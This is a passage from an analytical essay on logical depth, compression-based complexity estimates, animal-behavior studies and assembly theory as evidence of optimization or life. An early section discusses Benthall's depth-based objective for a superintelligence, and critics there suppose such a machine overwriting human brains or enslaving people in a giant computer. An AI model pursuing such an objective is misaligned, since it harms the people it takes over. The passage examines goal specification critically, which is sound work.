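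Their criticism of Bennett is also partly mistaken. They treat logical depth as a variant of Kolmogorov complexity and object that such measures rank chaos above order. That is true of Kolmogorov complexity, which is higher for a dissolved frog than for a living one, but not of logical depth. Their complaint that logical depth ignores function is fair.

### Equally deep worlds

Leaving out function has consequences when people use depth as a goal. In *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, Sebastian Benthall looked for a goal that would stop an all-powerful machine from ending human history. His first formula was

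depth(u given h) ÷ depth(u)

where u describes the universe and h describes humanity. He hoped it would reward computations that build on what humans have done and penalize depth that has nothing to do with them.

A critic asked why the machine wouldn't overwrite human brains with something that solves logic problems. Benthall answered that this would lower the score, because it would increase the depth of the universe as a whole, which is in the denominator. The critic then suggested a world in which people are enslaved as parts of a giant computer. Benthall contrasted it with a world where everyone makes art about the human condition, and argued that only the art would really depend on humanity. The critic saw no reason to expect the two worlds to differ predictably in depth relative to fundamental physics. The giant computer looks simpler than the art world only to someone who describes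 both in human terms.

Another commenter asked whether the formula would prefer a future in which he doesn't stub his toe, and worried that people might produce the most depth while in pain. Benthall replied that he was trying to prevent extinction, not to create a utopia. During the discussion he decided his formula was wrong and tried others, which led to the difference he proposed in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*.

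The critic's point also applies to inference. If the slave factory and the art world can be equally deep, an observer who finds a deep record can't tell from its depth which of the two goals an optimizer was pursuing. To identify the goal, the observer has to find an objective that the record satisfies, and depth doesn't help choose one.

In *Universal ethics*, Delahaye and Vidal nevertheless argue that objects have value because they took a long computation to produce, which they make precise using logical depth. From this they derive three imperatives: to preserve organized complexity, to increase it and to promote it recursively. Taken literally, their view would give great value to the useless string left by a trillion rounds of hashing.

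## Estimating depth from recorded behavior

All of these arguments depend on being able to determine how deep a record is. No algorithm can do this for every string, so people have to rely on partial proofs or on substitutes that are easier to compute. Researchers have used one substitute to score the depth of behavior in ants, flies and rats.

### What an observer can prove

Suppose an observer has a record x and knows a short but slow program q that prints it. To prove that x is deep, the observer could run every possible program for t steps and add up the probabilities of those that print x. The total is Pₜ(x), the chance that a coin-tossed program prints x within t steps. The program q alone contributes 2^−|q| to the full probability P(x), so if

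Pₜ(x) < 2^−s × 2^−|q|

then Pₜ(x)/P(x) is below 2^−s, and x is more than t steps deep at s bits of significance.

This proof is simple but infeasible in practice. A program can read up to 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps, so proving a depth of 1,000 steps could require running about 10^301 programs.

Shallowness is easy to prove if the record has a short, fast program. A 50-bit program that prints a million zeros can't have more than 50 redundant bits, so the zeros are shallow at any significance level above 50 bits. But if the only known fast program copies the record out, the observer would have to prove that this program can't be compressed. Gregory Chaitin showed that no fixed set of axioms can prove that any string's complexity exceeds a certain limit, so such a proof is impossible for long records.

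Deep records tend to look random to observers who don't know how they were produced. Bennett considers this unavoidable in science, since at any time some phenomena will seem "more random and less deep" than they are. An observer who saw the 40,000-bit string produced by a trillion rounds of hashing would almost certainly mistake it for a record of coin tosses.

Bennett points out that if we know what process produced the record, we can work out how long a simulation of it would take. If the process started from something simple, the slow growth law makes it unlikely that the record is much deeper than that simulation time. Lower limits on depth are still hard to prove, because a shortcut might produce the same record faster.

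### Timing decompression

The crudest substitute is to compress the record with an ordinary program such as zip and time the decompression. The compressed file stands in for the shortest program, and the decompression time for its running time. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* (Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér, 2023) describes this as a practical approximation but notes that nobody can know in general how much longer the compressed file is than the shortest possible one.

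For deep records, decompression time is probably very far from logical depth. Programs like zip exploit repeated stretches and unequal frequencies of symbols. They find neither in the digits of pi or the result of a trillion rounds of hashing, so they store such strings almost verbatim, and decompressing them is little more than copying. Engineers also design these formats to decompress quickly, in time roughly proportional to the length of the output. Decompression time may therefore distinguish a record with some repetitive structure from one with none, but it can't reveal a depth much greater than the record's length.

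Compression doesn't work for very short records. The program bzip2 converts a list of six left or right turns, which is six bits of data, into a file of about 38 bytes, or 300 bits, nearly all of which is fixed overhead.

### Running trillions of tiny computers

Zenil and colleagues prefer the coding theorem method, which uses brute force instead of compression. It relies on Turing machines, very simple computers that move along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a table of rules. A machine with five internal states and two symbols has ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. The estimates come from a sample of 2,836 billion such machines, each started on a blank tape.

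Some of these machines halt and leave a string on the tape. The share that leaves a particular string is an estimate of its algorithmic probability, which in turn gives an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity (a share of one in 256 means 8 bits). The estimate of depth is the running time of the smallest and fastest machine that leaves the string.

Unlike zip, this method can find actual programs. As a check, Zenil and colleagues applied it to all strings of up to 12 bits. Estimated depth was low for strings with the lowest and highest estimated complexity and higher for those in between, as the theory predicts. This pattern disappeared when they used compression to estimate complexity.

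A five-state, two-symbol Turing machine has only ten rules, far too few to describe a hash function or a chess engine. An online collaboration proved in 2024 that any such machine that halts does so within 47,176,870 steps, so no depth estimate from these machines can exceed that. The method also has no significance level, which makes it about as unstable as defining depth by the shortest program alone.

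For longer records, the researchers cut the string into short blocks, which may overlap. They estimate the complexity of each distinct block, add the base-2 logarithm of the number of times it occurs, and sum the results. If a record consists of one 12-bit block repeated 1,024 times, the repetitions add only 10 bits. This method detects short patterns and repetition but misses a long computation that connects all the blocks. A 40,000-bit string produced by a trillion rounds of hashing would get about the same score as 40,000 coin tosses, because both would break up into more than 3,000 unremarkable 12-bit blocks.

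### Depth for weaker computers

*Feasible Depth* (2007), by the computer scientists David Doty and Philippe Moser, instead weakens the computer in the definition. Its finite-state depth allows only machines with a fixed amount of memory, however long the sequence is. A sequence is deep in this sense if, for any limit on machine size, some larger machine can reproduce long stretches of it from shorter descriptions, saving at least a fixed percentage of each stretch's length. Polynomial-time depth limits running time rather than memory. Roughly, a sequence is deep in this sense if, for any polynomial time limit, some method with a larger polynomial limit predicts it better.

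Both versions keep the main features of Bennett's theory, namely that simple and random sequences are shallow and that a slow growth law holds. But both apply to infinite sequences, and every real record is finite, so nobody can observe whether larger machines would keep doing better.

Both measures also miss a lot. No finite-state machine can compress the binary counting numbers written one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), even though a few lines of code print them, so the finite-state measure can't distinguish this sequence from coin tosses. Polynomial-time depth handles that sequence correctly but counts everything that a polynomial-time program can generate as shallow, because once one method predicts a sequence perfectly, no other method can do better. That includes the output of a process that takes n^10 steps to produce n bits, or 10^30 steps for a 1,000-bit record.

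### What a limited learner can pick up

Finzi and colleagues start from a learner with limited computing power. They consider only models that run within that limit and choose the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. The information in that model is the data's "epiplexity". The rest looks random to that learner, even if a faster computer could predict it.

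A simple way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network on the data and plot its prediction error. The estimate is the area between this curve and the final error. If the error falls steadily from 1 bit per symbol to 0.6 over the first million symbols and then stays there, the area is a triangle of ½ × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 200,000 bits. With coin tosses the error never falls, and with a string of zeros it falls almost at once, so both have very little epiplexity.

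Coin tosses and zeros are shallow too, but depth and epiplexity differ in other cases. The result of a trillion rounds of hashing is probably very deep, yet it has almost no epiplexity because a limited learner can't predict any of it. A machine that follows a table of 10,000 random bits over and over gives a learner plenty to learn, but its output is shallow because a program that contains the table can print it quickly. Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. Language models learn English text better forwards than backwards, whereas reversing a text hardly changes its depth because a computer can reverse it quickly.

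Epiplexity may be a better guide than depth to how much an observer can learn from a record, but it does not estimate depth and is no better as a sign of an optimizer. In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, simple rules produce objects that move and interact predictably. Finzi and colleagues use these objects as an example of structure that a limited learner can discover, yet the rules encode no goal.

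### Directions from an ant

Zenil and colleagues tested their tools on three published sets of animal data. The first came from Zhanna Reznikova and Boris Ryabko, who studied how ants pass on directions. A scout ant found sugar syrup at a randomly chosen end of a maze of left-or-right forks, then returned to its team of foragers. The experiments involved 335 scouts and their teams, with 338 trials in mazes of two to six forks. Foragers that had not been in contact with a successful scout took 10 to 15 times as long to find the food as those that had.

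The experimenters also timed how long scouts spent passing on each path. The 2023 study compares the average times for 15 paths with several measures of complexity. These are eight of the paths, with 0 for a right turn and 1 for a left turn:

| Path | Average time (seconds) | Estimated complexity (bits) | Estimated depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 72 | 3 | 2 |
| 110 | 69 | 6 | 3 |
| 000 | 75 | 4 | 3 |
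| 0110 | 120 | 7 | 4 |
| 00101 | 150 | 7 | 5 |
| 000000 | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| 101010 | 130 | 8 | 7 |
| 001000 | 220 | 7 | 7 |

Zenil and colleagues report that the time taken to communicate a path has a correlation of 0.82 with the path's estimated complexity and 0.75 with its estimated depth. The correlation is 0.62 for Shannon entropy, which here measures only how evenly a path is divided between left and right turns, and 0.61 and 0 for two compression programs. They conclude that more complex and deeper paths take longer to communicate, and that this gives the original researchers' informal impression a formal basis.

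The depth scores depend only on the number of turns, so they don't support that conclusion. In all 15 cases, a path of two to five turns has a score equal to its length, and a path of six turns has a score of 7. Six identical turns (000000) and the more varied 001000 therefore both score 7, although scouts needed 88 seconds for the first and 220 for the second. A Turing machine needs at least one step to write each symbol, so these scores are close to the lowest possible. The printed values give a correlation of about 0.64 between depth and time, not 0.75, and the number of turns correlates with time just as well. The complexity estimates are more informative, since they give 000000 a score of 5 and 001000 a score of 7.

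No method could do much better with such short strings. By Bennett's rule of thumb, depth becomes robust only for messages longer than a few thousand bits, which is hundreds of times the length of the longest path. Having only 64 possible six-turn paths also leaves very little room for significance. Zenil and colleagues point out that their complexity estimates remain fairly stable with other samples of Turing machines or with cellular automata. But this shows only that different tiny computers give roughly the same answer about which short strings are simple.

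The paths are also a strange place to look for the ants' own computations. The experimenters placed the food at random, so the correct directions were random too. A scout that passed them on was copying random bits, like the robot that writes down lock combinations.

### Flies in a blank arena

The second data set came from Maye and colleagues, who tethered fruit flies inside an illuminated cylinder and measured how hard they tried to turn left or right. One group saw only a blank white wall, and their turning had no effect on what they saw. The second group saw a single black stripe and the third saw evenly spaced dashes, and flies in both groups could rotate their surroundings by trying to turn. The three groups had 6, 18 and 13 flies, and a 30-minute recording contained about 38,000 data points.

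Zenil and colleagues converted the recordings to sequences of left and right turns. The sequences from the blank arena were the furthest from random and had the highest median depth score. This fits Maye and colleagues' own finding that these flies did not turn at random. Zenil and colleagues take their result as evidence that a fly's brain does more than respond to inputs. They suggest that flies without a stimulus try out different strategies, perhaps to provoke feedback.

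The data are good evidence against purely random turning but weak evidence of strategy, because a fly that twisted left and right in a fixed rhythm would also be far from random. The recordings are long enough to meet Bennett's requirement, but the method examines only short stretches at a time and would miss any longer computation. The comparison between groups is hard to interpret because what the flies in the striped and dashed arenas saw depended on their own turns. It would be fairer to measure the depth of their behavior relative to what they saw.

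### Rats against a predictor

In the third experiment, by Tervo and colleagues, a rat chose between a left and a right hole and got a reward only if a computer had failed to predict its choice. Twelve rats played against each of three computer opponents. The first opponent exploited only clear statistical biases in the rats' choices, and the second exploited weaker ones too. The third used machine learning to combine many weak trends into a strong prediction.

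The rats needed 100 to 300 trials on average to start outsmarting the first opponent. They then settled on simple patterns, such as alternating between left-left-right and right-right-left, and kept collecting rewards. They took longer to succeed against the second opponent, and both their depth scores and the opponent's were higher. Against the third, the rats' choices looked random and their depth scores fell again.

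Zenil and colleagues conclude that the depth of a rat's behavior always ends up matching its opponent's, and that rats simulate randomness when they can't win by strategy. They also propose that how quickly a rat outsmarts its opponent could be an objective measure of intelligence, though the rats' rankings against different opponents did not correlate. Some of the match in depth may be automatic, since one can calculate the opponent's predictions from the rat's choices and rewards.

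The rats were clearly optimizing, because they changed how they played until they got more rewards. But their depth scores are poor evidence of this. Alternating between two simple patterns is shallow, and so is random play, which is the best strategy against a good enough predictor. Coin flips would have produced much the same record as the rats that faced the third opponent. Zenil and colleagues suggest that a rat has to keep track of its recent choices to seem random, which would add depth, but the depth score they measured went down.

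The change of opponent is much better evidence. The experimenters made the old strategy fail and then watched whether the rats found another way to get the reward, much like the test in which the box rejects the puzzle solver's first correct answer.

### The assembly index

Chemists have tried to detect natural selection with a different measure, the assembly index. This is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (Bieniawski, 2026) gives two strings as examples. The string 01010101 takes three steps, which join 0 and 1, then two copies of 01, then two copies of 0101. The string 00011101 has less repetition and takes six steps.

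For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds. The number of possible molecules grows rapidly with the number of steps, so chance might produce one copy of a complicated molecule but is very unlikely to produce thousands. According to *Assembly Spaces* (2026), a high index combined with many copies is therefore strong evidence of selection.

Marshall, Mathis and colleagues tested this idea in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (2021). They simulated random assembly and found that the chance of forming a given molecule falls to about one in 10^23 at an assembly index between 15 and 20. They then used a mass spectrometer to break more than 100 known molecules into fragments and weigh the fragments. The number of distinct fragment peaks had a correlation of 0.89 with the index, so they could estimate the index of an unknown molecule by counting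 its peaks.

Their samples included bacteria, yeast, beer, whisky, coal, granite, a meteorite and mixtures from experiments on the origin of life. Only samples from living things had an index above about 15. Bay sediment and some of the whisky fell below that even though living things had made or altered them, so a low index doesn't rule out life.

Marshall and colleagues measured samples of known origin to check how often lifeless sources get high scores, and none of the lifeless samples in their collection did. Logical depth has not had this kind of test.

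In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* (2024), Hazen, Burns and colleagues then looked for exceptions among minerals. Some minerals contain large clusters of atoms that probably form in water before the crystal grows. The counting method used to set the threshold of 15 gives an index of 20 for a cluster in ewingite and 21 for one in ilmajokite. A stricter method gives 18 for both, but it would probably also lower the threshold to 13 or 14.

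According to Hazen and colleagues, ilmajokite forms without any biological influence. Ewingite forms in the presence of oxygen, which on Earth comes mainly from photosynthesis, but they argue that a lifeless planet could acquire oxygen in other ways. They calculated these indices from crystal structures rather than measuring them with a mass spectrometer. Their result refutes the claim that only life can make such complex molecules, but the test might still work well for organic samples.

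### Assembly, compression and copying

The assembly index counts the steps in the shortest way to build an object, not the computation needed to arrive at its design, so it does not measure depth. Building a string of n symbols takes at most n − 1 joins, but the string's depth can be vastly greater. A sequence of coin tosses has a high index because it contains few long repeated parts, but it is shallow.

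Assembly theory deals with random objects by requiring many copies, but random objects can easily be copied too. Bennett mentions a soup in which enzymes have replicated random, biologically meaningless DNA molecules. Each sequence would have a high assembly index and exist in many copies, though nothing selected it and it would be shallow relative to the enzymes. The soup would be good evidence of life, since enzymes come from living things, but not evidence that anything had optimized the sequences.

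Critics say the index is only a compression measure under another name. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) places the index in the same family as zip and argues that popular compression algorithms reproduce the theory's results. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that the index does better than other compression methods or that natural selection favors it. Hector Zenil, the lead author of the animal study, also co-wrote a critique, *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, 2024).

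For strings, the mathematics largely supports the critics. Bieniawski relies on a proof that the index equals the size of the smallest set of rules that builds the string by joining two pieces at a time. Finding that set is a standard problem in data compression. An algorithm can always compute the index, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, but doing so becomes impractical for long strings. Bieniawski tested eight compression algorithms on 408 strings, and they approximated the index well in many cases. On binary strings with the highest possible index for their length, the most accurate algorithm overestimated it by only 4% on average. But the index differs from the simplest kind of Shannon entropy, which depends only on how often each symbol occurs. The strings 01010101 and 00011101 both contain four 0s and four 1s, yet the first takes three steps to build and the second takes six.

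*Metrology of Complexity and Implications for the Study of the Emergence* (2026) defends the index on the grounds that, unlike information measures, it doesn't require assigning probabilities to an undefinable space of possibilities. The paper also points out that three laboratory techniques give consistent values for the index. Neither side's argument settles whether the index is good evidence of life, because even an ordinary compression measure would be good evidence if lifeless chemistry almost never scored highly on it.

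As of late 2026, the dispute continues. *Assembly Spaces* still cites the threshold of 15, for molecules with more than 10,000 copies, as an experimental result. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use machine learning to estimate the index from mass spectra without knowing the molecules' structures. They propose the method for space missions but say that careful calibration and standard instrument settings would make it more reliable. *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism* argues that complexity means little without geological context, because lifeless chemistry can produce complex mixtures and laboratory procedures can distort them. A simple pattern of organic matter and minerals in the right place may be better evidence than a complex molecule that arrived by contamination.
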